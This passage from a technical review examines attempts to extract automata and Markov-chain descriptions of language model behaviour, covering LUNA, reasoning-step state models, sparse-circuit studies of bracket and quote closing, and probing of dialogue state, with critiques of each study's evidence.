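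A second case study tested how closely an automaton could match GPT-2 when the model wrote numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time. Carrasco and colleagues spent up to 30 seconds learning the automaton, then compared 10,000 numbers sampled from it with 10,000 sampled from GPT-2. Statistical tests found no significant difference in the numbers or their lengths. When GPT-2 could use any of its 994 numeric tokens, the automaton still matched it on the first digit, but a finer comparison found a clear difference.

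These automata can replace GPT-2 in calculations, as the HMMs trained to forecast toxic text do. Their states come from a definite rule, so the states are not artifacts of clustering, but their number depends on the guide and the width of the intervals. Much of the automata's structure also comes from the guide, which serves as the input abstraction.

### Clustering the activations of Llama

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the older clustering approach to try to flag untrustworthy outputs, such as false answers and faulty code, from three models that are now obsolete: Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct.

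Llama-7b's activations for a single token contain 131,072 numbers, 4,096 in each of 32 layers. LUNA first shortens this vector with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. It then divides the reduced space into states in one of two ways. The first is a grid that cuts each of 3, 5 or 10 dimensions into equal intervals, much as Omlin and Giles divided the range of each neuron. With ten dimensions and ten intervals, the grid has 10 billion cells, nearly all of them empty. The second keeps 512 to 2,048 dimensions and sorts the activations into 200, 400 or 600 clusters.

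Counting how often one state follows another gives a Markov chain. LUNA can also fit a hidden Markov model that treats these states as its observed symbols. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of these choices.

To detect false answers, they scored each state by the average truthfulness of the answers that had passed through it. They then scored a new answer by averaging the scores of the states it visited. In one example, the model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air, and the state at the word "denser" scored just 0.01. To detect inputs in an unusual style and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the model, they used the probabilities of the transitions instead, expecting unusual inputs to lead to rare transitions.

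The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Task | Mean AUC | Best AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual style | 0.55–0.63 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | 0.59–0.62 | 0.80–0.83 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.64–0.67 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Faulty code (HumanEval) | 0.69 | 0.90 |
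| Faulty code (MBPP) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Poor summaries of code | 0.66–0.70 | 0.70–0.74 |

The means are modest, and they include only the settings in which normal and abnormal cases had significantly different transition probabilities. These made up 20% to 64% of the settings, depending on the task and model. The best result, 0.90, came from one of many settings tried on a set of only 164 programming problems. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, no setting scored above 0.73.

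The best detectors of false answers and faulty code barely use the automaton. Their score is an average over the states visited, so the order of the states doesn't affect it. The method is therefore a classifier that first sorts activations into groups. The best detectors use the transitions only on the two tasks with unusual inputs, which had the lowest mean scores, although those tasks may simply be harder. The more elaborate HMMs were not among the top five settings on any task. Song and colleagues discuss SAPLMA, an ordinary classifier trained on hidden activations, but they did not run the two methods on the same task, so LUNA offers no evidence that an automaton detects more than an ordinary classifier would.

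### Markov chains over reasoning steps

Several papers build Markov chains from chains of thought, with each state covering a whole step of reasoning instead of a token. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2025) clusters the hidden activations of each step. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses another language model to label each step by its purpose. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan et al., 2026) looks for changes in how the activations move from sentence to sentence.

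| Study | One step is | States | How they chose the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | A marked step in the text | 5 clusters | Fixed in advance |
| Chang and colleagues | A block of text between blank lines | 4 categories | Chosen by hand |
| Harrasse and colleagues | A sentence | About 3 to 6 in use, on average | By a statistical criterion that penalises extra states |

Yu and colleagues studied three small models on questions about mathematics, facts and everyday situations. They summarised each step of a solution as 64 numbers, sorted the steps into five clusters and named each cluster after reading its text. For Llama on a set of social questions, the names included "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". Most solutions moved through the clusters in a consistent order, and Yu and colleagues took this as evidence of meaningful phases of reasoning.

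The order probably has a simpler cause in how the 64 numbers are computed. They are the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that adds up the activations of all the steps so far. Each new step can only increase these eigenvalues or leave them the same, so they grow as the solution gets longer. Clustering them will tend to separate early steps from late ones, and the clusters will then appear in order regardless of the text's content. The cluster names also fit poorly, since "scenario description" comes fourth of the five, after "answer synthesis". Yu and colleagues report no test with shuffled steps, which could have revealed this problem, and no interventions on the states.

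The four categories in PRISM are setup, analysis, verification and final answer. They come from the text, so they can't be artifacts of clustering, but they describe the model's writing rather than its computation. Chang and colleagues applied them to four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of problems. The table gives the average probability of each transition between categories.

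| Current step | Setup next | Analysis next | Verification next | Final answer next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setup | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Analysis | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Verification | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Final answer | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Four states are too few even for predicting the next category. A final-answer step is followed by another with probability 0.77 if the step before it was also a final answer, but 0.32 if that step was analysis. A chain that conditions on the last two categories, which needs up to 16 states, fitted better in nearly every case.

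Verification led back to analysis 34% of the time in correct solutions and 28% of the time in failed ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that failed solutions tend to get stuck in checking. But models fail more often on hard problems, which may also require more checking, so the repeated checking could result from the difficulty rather than cause the failure. The researchers compared averages over many solutions and did not test whether the chain could predict that a particular solution would fail.

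They also looked for hidden states within each category. They sorted the activations at every layer into "regimes", choosing the number of regimes that gave the most clearly separated clusters, and found that the regime at the end of a step sometimes helped predict the next category. In Bespoke-Stratos-7B, setup steps that ended in one regime led to another setup step 80% of the time, while those that ended in a different regime did so 35% of the time. Some of these figures look unreliable. For one regime, the main results give a 98% chance that verification comes next, but the corresponding row in the appendix contains only zeros, which suggests that few if any setup steps ended there.

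The closest thing to an intervention was adding "Be concise" to the prompt. With this change, that model switched between analysis and verification more often, and its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 38.9%, or by about six of the 198 questions. This shows that a prompt can change the transition table, but it does not test whether any hidden state affects the output.

### "Policy states" in reasoning models

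Harrasse and colleagues ran far more controls. They compared four ordinary language models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, with versions trained for reasoning. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and used a small neural network, the encoder, to compress them into a shorter vector z. They then fitted a switching dynamical system, in which z changes according to one of several linear rules:

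z(t+1) = A(s) z(t) + b(s) + noise

The state s determines which matrix A and vector b apply, and it changes from sentence to sentence as a Markov chain. This resembles an ISAN, except that s, rather than the token, selects the matrix. The states often matched recognisable activities. In the reasoning version of the smallest model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

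They report that reasoning training gives the models a richer set of states. The most consistent change, found in all four models, was that the transition probabilities moved further from random switching, where every next state is equally likely. However, this distance is closely tied to two simpler quantities, the probability p that a model stays in its current state and the number of states K. If none of the other K − 1 states is more likely than under random switching, the distance is exactly p − 1/K. The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's averages, using the effective number of states in use as K.

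| Model | Version | States in use | Chance of staying | Distance from random switching | p − 1/K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | Ordinary | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | Reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| | Reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | Ordinary | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| | Reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
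| Qwen 32B | Ordinary | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | Reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The formula reproduces every figure to within about 0.02, so the reported change mostly reflects how many states the method found and how long the model stayed in them. It provides little information about which state follows which, and an automaton would add that information.

The persistence of the states is better supported. With the number of states fixed at five, the reasoning version stayed in its state longer for all three models and on all four sets of problems. This held when Harrasse and colleagues trained the encoder without rewarding it for placing neighbouring sentences close together, which could have created the persistence artificially. It also held for the two Qwen models when the comparison was limited to problems that both versions had solved. On those problems, the 14-billion-parameter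 model stayed in a state for an average of 8.7 sentences after reasoning training and 2.9 before. Shuffling the sentences made the states much shorter in most cases, so their length depends on the order of the text.

Persistence also depends on the number of states, though. Harrasse and colleagues prove that if the method has one state too many, it can split a real state into copies that follow the same rule. The system then seems to switch states more often, but the predictions stay the same, so checking how well they fit the data cannot reveal the mistake.

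The states also improve predictions only slightly. On two sets of mathematics problems, switching between rules explained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the variation in the next vector than a single linear rule did. The gain was larger for the ordinary version than for the reasoning version in all six comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training makes the states more important.

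Two experiments tested whether the states matter. In the first, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but assigned them to the wrong states, and the predictions became much worse. They call this a causal intervention, but it changes only the surrogate, not the language model. The result shows that the rules differ from one another.

The second experiment changed an ordinary model's activations while it ran. Every 20 tokens, the researchers found the state nearest to the model's current activations, looked up the state most likely to come next in the reasoning version, and pushed the activations in the direction that state's rule predicted. They tested this on problems the ordinary model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, it solved 22% to 60% of them within eight attempts, depending on the model and the problems.

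The comparison with 0% is misleading because the experiment used only problems that the models had already failed. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time, and eight fresh attempts without any pushes will then succeed at least once about 34% of the time. Chance could therefore explain the lower results, though a 60% success rate would require the model to solve the problem in about 11% of attempts. A fair test would compare the pushes with fresh attempts and with equally strong pushes in random directions. The experiment also barely tests the transitions, because the reasoning models stayed in the same state about 80% of the time, so the most likely next state was usually the current one.

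Harrasse and colleagues also used the states to choose between partly finished solutions. They started four solutions, kept the most promising one after a quarter of the allowed length, and later chose among the completed answers. This beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain, 12.5 points, was on a set of only 21 problems. The states may well contain useful information about whether a solution is going wrong, but the selection score combined them with other measures from the encoder. A classifier trained on the same activations might also do as well, which the comparison with a majority vote doesn't test.

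### Features linked through the text

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic described another kind of automaton in a one-layer transformer. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. Some features made a particular token more likely, and that token then activated another feature at the next position. The researchers called these chains "finite state automata".

Such a chain can produce the names of constants in program text, such as `MAX_ARRAY_SIZE`. One feature responds to the capitalised words and makes an underscore more likely. The underscore activates a second feature, which makes another capitalised word more likely, so the two features form a loop with two states.

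The transitions in this loop go through the written text, as in models that write down their state in a chain of thought. A researcher can therefore test the description by changing a single token and checking which feature becomes active. The loop predicts which feature will come next, which a classifier that only recognises the current feature cannot do. A simple table of which tokens tend to follow which would predict the same sequence of capitals and underscores, but the loop also describes which parts of the model produce that sequence.

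These states are features rather than clusters of whole activation vectors, but they still depend on the method. A larger sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several, which would add states without any change in the model. Several features are also usually active at once, so a loop describes only part of what the model represents. In a one-layer transformer, a feature affects the next token almost directly, but in a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel its effect before it reaches the output. A diagram that links features only through tokens would therefore leave out much of a deeper model's computation.

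## What does the tracking of brackets and quotation marks show about extracting one behaviour?

Tracking brackets and quotation marks is the best-studied narrow behaviour in language models. The rules are simple enough that we can write the correct automaton by hand, and several groups have traced how particular models follow them. None of these groups extracted an automaton, but we can compare the handwritten one, which an extraction should find, with the mechanisms inside the models.

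### A recipe for partial extraction

Suppose a researcher wants to extract an automaton that decides only whether `)` or `]` closes the innermost open bracket in Python code. This takes four steps.

1. Fix a narrow set of inputs, such as single lines of code with at most two brackets open at once.
2. Map the tokens to the symbols `(`, `[`, `)` and `]`, and discard everything else. A token such as `])` becomes two symbols.
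3. Read off one output. The researcher compares the probabilities of `)` and `]` as the next token and records the likelier one, or "none" if both are very unlikely.
4. Learn a machine for this output alone with L*, then measure its fidelity on code that the learner did not use.

The third step works only where a bracket could plausibly close. After a comma, both closing brackets are unlikely even if several brackets are open, so each query should end with something like a number or a name.

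The researcher also needs a rule for turning symbols back into text, because L* proposes strings of symbols but the model reads code. The string `([` could become `print([3` or `total = (x, [3`. If the model closes one of these correctly and the other wrongly, the symbols alone don't determine its answer, so no automaton that reads only these symbols can describe the model's behaviour. It is therefore worth trying several texts for each string.

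For two bracket types and a depth of at most two, the correct machine has seven states besides the reject state, one for each possible list of open brackets.

| Open brackets | Reads `(` | Reads `[` | Reads `)` | Reads `]` | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | `(` | `[` | Reject | Reject | None |
| `(` | `((` | `([` | None | Reject | `)` |
| `[` | `[(` | `[[` | Reject | None | `]` |
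| `((` | Reject | Reject | `(` | Reject | `)` |
| `([` | Reject | Reject | Reject | `(` | `]` |
| `[(` | Reject | Reject | `[` | Reject | `)` |
| `[[` | Reject | Reject | Reject | `[` | `]` |

The machine has only three outputs but needs all seven states, because they must also record the outer bracket. With eight states and four symbols, L* needs at most 8² × 5 = 320 membership queries, plus a small term for counterexamples, so the extraction would take little compute.

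A language model has no reject state of its own, because it keeps predicting tokens after `(]` as it does after any other prefix. The researcher can leave prefixes with mismatched brackets out of the queries, and the seven states remain distinct.

The machine leaves out the names and numbers between the brackets, the brackets' positions in the text and the model's confidence. It treats a bracket inside a comment or a quoted string like any other, unless the input abstraction removes it. It also doesn't show how the model computes the answer.

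### How a sparse model closes a string

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes circuits hard to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

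They tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that still performed each task well. To remove a neuron or channel, they fixed its activation at its average over the training data. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string with `')` or `")`, depending on whether it opened with `('` or `("`. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and nine edges, each a nonzero weight.

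1. The opening token's embedding feeds two neurons in the first feed-forward layer. One is a "quote detector", which produces a positive value for both kinds of mark. The other is a "quote type classifier", which produces a positive value for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote.
2. At later positions, an attention head in layer 10 attends to the token that the quote detector marked.
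3. The head copies the classifier's value from that token to the current position.
4. A positive value makes `")` more likely, and a negative value makes `')` more likely.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and that the model fails when they delete the circuit's edges.

The three-state quotation machine gives the same answers on these inputs, but it carries the state "inside double quotes" forward from one character to the next. The sparse model stores the quote type at the opening token and looks it up from each later position. A researcher would therefore have to change the value at the opening token to change the answer for the rest of the string.

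An ordinary model may use a similar method. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translated each model's activations into the other's. They gave both models a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's internal representation of the quote type from double to single, and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. This shows that a direction in the ordinary model's activations plays the same role as the sparse model's representation of the quote type, but it doesn't show that the rest of the two circuits match.

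Training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain the largest models completely.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. The correct machine has three states: outside a list, in a flat list, and in a nested list. Gao and colleagues were "reasonably confident" that the sparse model used a different procedure, based on an average.

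- The embedding of `[` writes to three channels, which mark the token as an opening bracket.
- An attention head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token so far. It therefore computes the average of the bracket marker over the text and writes it to one channel, which serves as a measure of depth.
- A head in layer 4 compares this measure with a threshold and makes `]]` more likely only if the measure is high enough.

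On the task's usual inputs, this channel takes three distinguishable values, one for text outside a list, one for text in a flat list and one for text in a nested list. These correspond to the machine's three states, so clustering the values would probably recover the states. But the circuit suggests two ways to make the model fail that the machine does not suggest.

Lengthening a nested list should make the model mistake it for a flat one. Suppose the marker is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A nested list with two opening brackets among 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a flat list of the same length with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05. If the nested list grows to 200 tokens without more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.01, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did close long nested lists with a single bracket,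 and that similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

In the three-state machine, ordinary tokens leave the state unchanged, so the length of the list makes no difference. As with parity, L* might miss the error if its search for counterexamples stopped before reaching a long enough list. If L* did find the error, the machine would need many more states to describe it. A machine that tracked the numbers of opening brackets and tokens, within the model's usual limit of 256 tokens, would need up to 33,153 states to represent what the circuit does with one average.

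The other way is to put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These raised the average, and the model closed a flat list with `]]`. Whether an extraction would reveal this depends on the input abstraction. If the abstraction treats brackets in comments like any others, the extracted machine will also count them and match the model's output, so the researcher may not notice that the answer is wrong in Python. If the abstraction ignores comments, as Python does, the model will give different answers for texts that map to the same symbols, but the researcher would see this only if the test texts included comments.

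The circuit descriptions may themselves be wrong. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the method on three tasks in simple English. One test applied the pruning procedure to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The procedure found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" with similar accuracy took about ten nodes. So the procedure can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

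In another test, the circuits predicted "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong. The pruning had used only sentences with one man and one woman, where a rule based on the wrong name also gives the right answer.

The replication set the removed activations to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. It also didn't cover brackets or quotation marks. The evidence for the bracket circuit goes beyond its small size and accuracy, because it also correctly predicted errors in the complete model on new inputs.

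### Looking up the matching bracket

Averaging can give the nesting depth, but with several types of bracket, the model also has to track the type of the innermost open bracket. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this with two-layer transformers that had one attention head per layer. They trained some on Dyck-(20,10), for which the smallest automaton has about 10^13 states, and others on four harder versions with up to 40 types and a depth of 18. The smallest automaton for the hardest version has about 7 × 10^28 states, while the transformer that learned it had 137,984 parameters.

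The original models were between 98.2% and 100% accurate on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket, and all the models on the harder versions were more than 99.8% accurate. In the second layer, the position that predicts a closing bracket put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the models depended on this by blocking attention from each such position to the matching opening bracket. On the harder versions, long-distance accuracy (measured from 0 to 1) fell by 0.967 on average, to almost exactly what a model would get by guessing among the bracket types.

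| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 14 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

The models therefore had no other usable copy of the bracket type. Blocking attention to a random position reduced accuracy by only 0.014, but this is a weak comparison because the other positions together received less than 2% of the attention. Blocking attention to an open bracket of the wrong type would be a weak test for the same reason, so the fall to chance level is the more informative result.

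Sharma and colleagues found further evidence using activation patching. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activations at the closing position. Restoring them before the second layer's attention had no effect, so the bracket type had not yet reached that position. Restoring them after it always corrected the prediction, but this was guaranteed because the rest of the computation at that position depends only on the restored activations.

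The transformer finds the relevant bracket in the earlier text when that bracket is needed, whereas a program with a stack or a recurrent network would update a record of open brackets after every symbol.

Sharma and colleagues also used probes to read the depth of brackets and the distance between them in the nesting structure. On new strings similar to the training data, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. They then removed the directions that the probes used. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions. Removing eight of the 64 dimensions, chosen by the distance probe, reduced accuracy by 0.015, while removing eight random dimensions reduced it by 0.485. With 16 dimensions, the losses were 0.316 and 0.625, so distance looks unimportant only when few dimensions are removed.

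Another experiment suggests that the models do use depth or distance, although the results above seem to show that they don't. Attention compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier one. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching opening bracket fell by 0.778 with eight dimensions and by 0.890 with 32.

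The timing of the interventions probably explains the difference. The probes read the activations from the final layer, after attention has found the opening bracket, so removing depth there would be too late to disrupt the search. Depth would be useful earlier, because the matching opening bracket is the most recent one that raised the nesting to its current depth. The models may therefore use depth to find the bracket but not afterwards. Keeping only the probes' directions in the queries and keys also disrupted attention, so the search depends on other information too.

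The mechanism varied between runs. One additional transformer reached similar accuracy by looking up the bracket in the first layer. The researchers also tested four transformers on matching a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth failed only when the researchers blocked attention in both layers. All of these models were tiny, and in each task a single earlier token determined the answer. A task that requires combining several pieces of information may depend less on a single lookup.

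Sparse autoencoders can also find features that resemble parts of an automaton's state. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, applied them to a two-layer transformer trained on two types of bracket. One feature was active only above a certain nesting depth, and others took related values at an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket. But in two other small artificial languages, changing comparable features had no visible effect on the generated text. One of these features marked the point where an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part, and the model added the correct number of parts whatever value the researchers gave the feature.

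### Depth limits and longer strings

A transformer can also recognise correct bracket strings without looking up any particular bracket or keeping a running state. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a construction for one bracket type and a maximum depth of two. It first marks all neighbouring pairs that match. In `(())(()())`, this marks the three inner pairs and leaves `()()`. It then ignores the marked brackets and repeats the step, which here marks the remaining two pairs. The string is correct if no bracket remains unmarked. An automaton would track the depth as it read the string from left to right, but this construction works on the whole string at once and never computes the depth.

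The construction shows what a transformer could do, but a trained transformer may be less reliable. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on strings with one or two bracket types, nested at most four deep. When the training and test strings were the same length, the transformers succeeded at every length up to 256. After training only on strings of up to 32 symbols, none succeeded at every longer length tested, up to 256. The researchers tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five runs of each.

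With one bracket type and no depth limit, one of these runs did succeed at every length up to 256. This is surprising because an automaton needs only five states and a reject state for a depth limit of four, whereas no finite automaton can handle unlimited depth, since every depth needs its own state. A transformer, however, has a simple solution to the unlimited task. A head that attends equally to all positions can compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, much as the sparse model measured the density of opening brackets. The number of states in the smallest automaton is therefore a poor guide to how easily a transformer will learn a rule that works on longer strings, though a single successful run is limited evidence.

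Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models with reasoning turned off, and none solved the bracket tasks at 128 symbols. GPT-5 had trouble with brackets even with reasoning, but the researchers suspect this was due to the answer format, which required the set of allowed next symbols at every position. These results therefore don't show that such models are unable to keep track of brackets in code.

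### Components that disagree

Parts of a model may compute the right closing bracket even when the model outputs the wrong one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were short lines of code such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. Each tokenizer had separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model had to choose the right token in one step.

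All seven models were at least 99% accurate with one or two parentheses. The table gives their accuracy with three and four parentheses. The models were all released in 2023 or earlier, so their error rates can't be used to judge current models.

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
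| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Each attention head and each feed-forward neuron adds to the residual stream, and the model computes its token scores from the total. Rai and colleagues converted each component's contribution into token scores separately and checked which of the four closing tokens it favoured.

Most components that did well were reliable for only one of the four numbers of parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 attention heads reached 70% accuracy for exactly one number, six for two, and only one for all four. That head, in layer 30, was almost always right, while the complete model averaged 96%. Rai and colleagues call reliable components "sound mechanisms" and unreliable ones "faulty mechanisms". The model errs when the faulty mechanisms outweigh the sound ones.

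Many components also raised the scores of several tokens at once. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b raised the score of a single parenthesis when its activation was negative, and the scores of both three and four parentheses when it was positive. On prompts that needed four, it therefore raised the score of a wrong answer, three, along with the right one. The model got the right answer only by adding up many such contributions.

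Rai and colleagues used this finding to try a repair. They ranked the attention heads by how many of the four cases each handled well and how selectively it favoured the right token, then multiplied the output of the best heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% in all four cases, except GPT-2 Small with four parentheses. The models still handled one and two parentheses correctly, so the change did not simply make longer closing tokens more likely.

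The repair had little effect on general programming ability when it changed only 20 heads. Accuracy on the HumanEval programming problems went from 30.5% to 29.9% for CodeLlama-7b, from 11.6% to 17.1% for Llama2-7b and from 10.4% to 11.0% for Pythia-6.9b.

In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so a circuit containing only one set would leave out a working alternative. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy with four parentheses, but strengthening five more that mattered at earlier positions reduced it to 4%.

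The prompts for each number of parentheses differed only in a three-digit number, so the tests show that a head can tell four prompt templates apart, not that it can match parentheses in general. The method also assumes that contributions simply add up, and it may miss components that work by suppressing others.

An automaton extracted from GPT-2 XL on these prompts would describe the original failure accurately. It would have a state for each depth, with the right output at depths one and two and the wrong output at three and four. But it would not show that the model contained heads that could correct the error.

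### Inputs that these tests leave out

An automaton has an entry for every combination of state and symbol, so it can show which inputs a study of the mechanism has missed. Rai and colleagues' prompts contain opening parentheses but no closing ones. A component that only counted opening parentheses would pass every test but fail on `print(str(454) + str(12`, where three parentheses have opened and only two are still open. The seven-state machine has 12 transitions that don't lead to the reject state, and six of them are for closing brackets. L* would have to test those six before it could propose the machine.

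The string-closing task has a similar gap. The prompts in each pair differ only in the opening mark, so a lone mark of either kind inside the string would close it in one of the two versions. The task therefore cannot test whether the model treats the apostrophe in `"it's"` as an ordinary character, as one of the quotation machine's nine entries specifies.

The circuit description also doesn't explain why the head would prefer the most recent opening mark. After `f('a') + g("b`, a head that attended equally to `('` and `("` would copy a mixture of the two types. Gao and colleagues mention that some channels in their models grow steadily through the text, which directs attention to recent tokens, so the model may handle this case correctly. A membership query would show whether it does, and a wrong answer would be a specific counterexample that the circuit description would have to account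 for.

Researchers could use an extracted machine in the same way to check a repair. After strengthening heads in GPT-2 XL, they could run L* on the changed model and compare the machine it extracts with the correct one. If the strengthened heads counted already-closed parentheses, the comparison could produce a short example of the error. HumanEval might not reveal it, since a model can fail a programming problem for many other reasons.

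## Do language models keep a dialogue state that could be extracted?

The small transformers that matched brackets looked up each opening bracket when they needed it, rather than keeping a running list of open ones. An assistant that books a restaurant has a similar task, because it must know what the user wants now, including any changes to the request. Dialogue systems traditionally store this information in an explicit state, so it is natural to look for the same state inside a language model.

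### A booking as an automaton

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user do something specific, such as find a hotel. Its dialogue state records what the user has asked for so far. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes this state as a set of triplets, each with a domain, a slot and a value, such as (Restaurant, food, Italian). The system updates the triplets when the user adds, changes or removes a constraint, then uses them to search a database. The state can also include requests for information, such as a phone number. Researchers often call the state a belief state, although it usually holds one value for each slot rather than a probability distribution.

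Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the centre. In the second turn, the user adds that the food should be Italian and asks for the phone number. In the third, the user changes the price range to moderate. An automaton would hold these states:

| After turn | Domain | Price range | Area | Food | Request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Restaurant | Cheap | Centre | Empty | None |
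| 2 | Restaurant | Cheap | Centre | Italian | Phone |
| 3 | Restaurant | Moderate | Centre | Italian | Phone |

Dialogue state looks like an ideal target for extraction. The input abstraction maps each message to a few symbols, such as "price = moderate", and the output is a database query that anyone can check. There are far too many combinations of slot values to list, but each slot can have its own small automaton.

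After the third turn, the automaton is in the same state as if the user had asked for a moderate price from the start, with no record of "cheap". By the Myhill–Nerode definition, this is correct only if no later message can depend on the old value. If the user might say "go back to my first price range", the automaton must store both values. A slot with three possible values then needs ten states instead of four: one for no value, three for a single value so far, and six for a current value with a different earlier one. Traces of an old value inside a model are therefore not necessarily a fault.

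### Reading the state from eight models

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked for a dialogue state in eight open models with roughly 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. The models wrote database queries from the conversation without first writing out a state. The conversations came from two standard collections, MultiWOZ and SGD (Schema-Guided Dialogue). MultiWOZ has 35 slots in seven domains, such as hotels and restaurants, and SGD covers 45 services.

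Dokme and Heck trained linear probes on activations at several positions. The most important was the decision point, the last position before the model starts writing its query. The table gives the range over the eight models on MultiWOZ. F1 falls when a probe misses active items or reports inactive ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the probe reads | Position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active domain | Decision point | F1 of 0.926–0.976 |
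| Slots that have a value | Decision point | F1 of 0.752–0.808 |
| Requests | Decision point | F1 of 0.662–0.802 |
| Exact value | Where the user stated it | 96.1–99.3% correct |
| Exact value | Decision point, three turns later | 18.2–31.3% correct |
| Exact value | Just after the slot's name in the query | 61.8–94.2% correct |

In the booking example, a probe at the decision point could usually detect that the user had set a price range, but not that the price was moderate. Clustering the activations there would probably produce, at best, an automaton that tracks which slots are filled.

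The high accuracy at the user's own words is expected, since the value is in the text there. The last row is more informative, because it shows that when Dokme and Heck added the slot's name to the query, the value became readable at the next position. The models seem to fetch a value when they are about to write it, much as the bracket transformers fetched the bracket type. But in Qwen-7B, names, times and booking numbers remained hard to read even after the slot's name, with accuracy between 3% and 36%.

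### What happens to the old value

In SGD, the researchers found 304 test cases in which a user changed a value. The probes chose between the old value and the new one, so guessing would be right half the time. At the words where the user stated the old value, the probes identified it in 87% to 90% of cases. At the words where the user stated the new value, they identified it in 89% to 94%.

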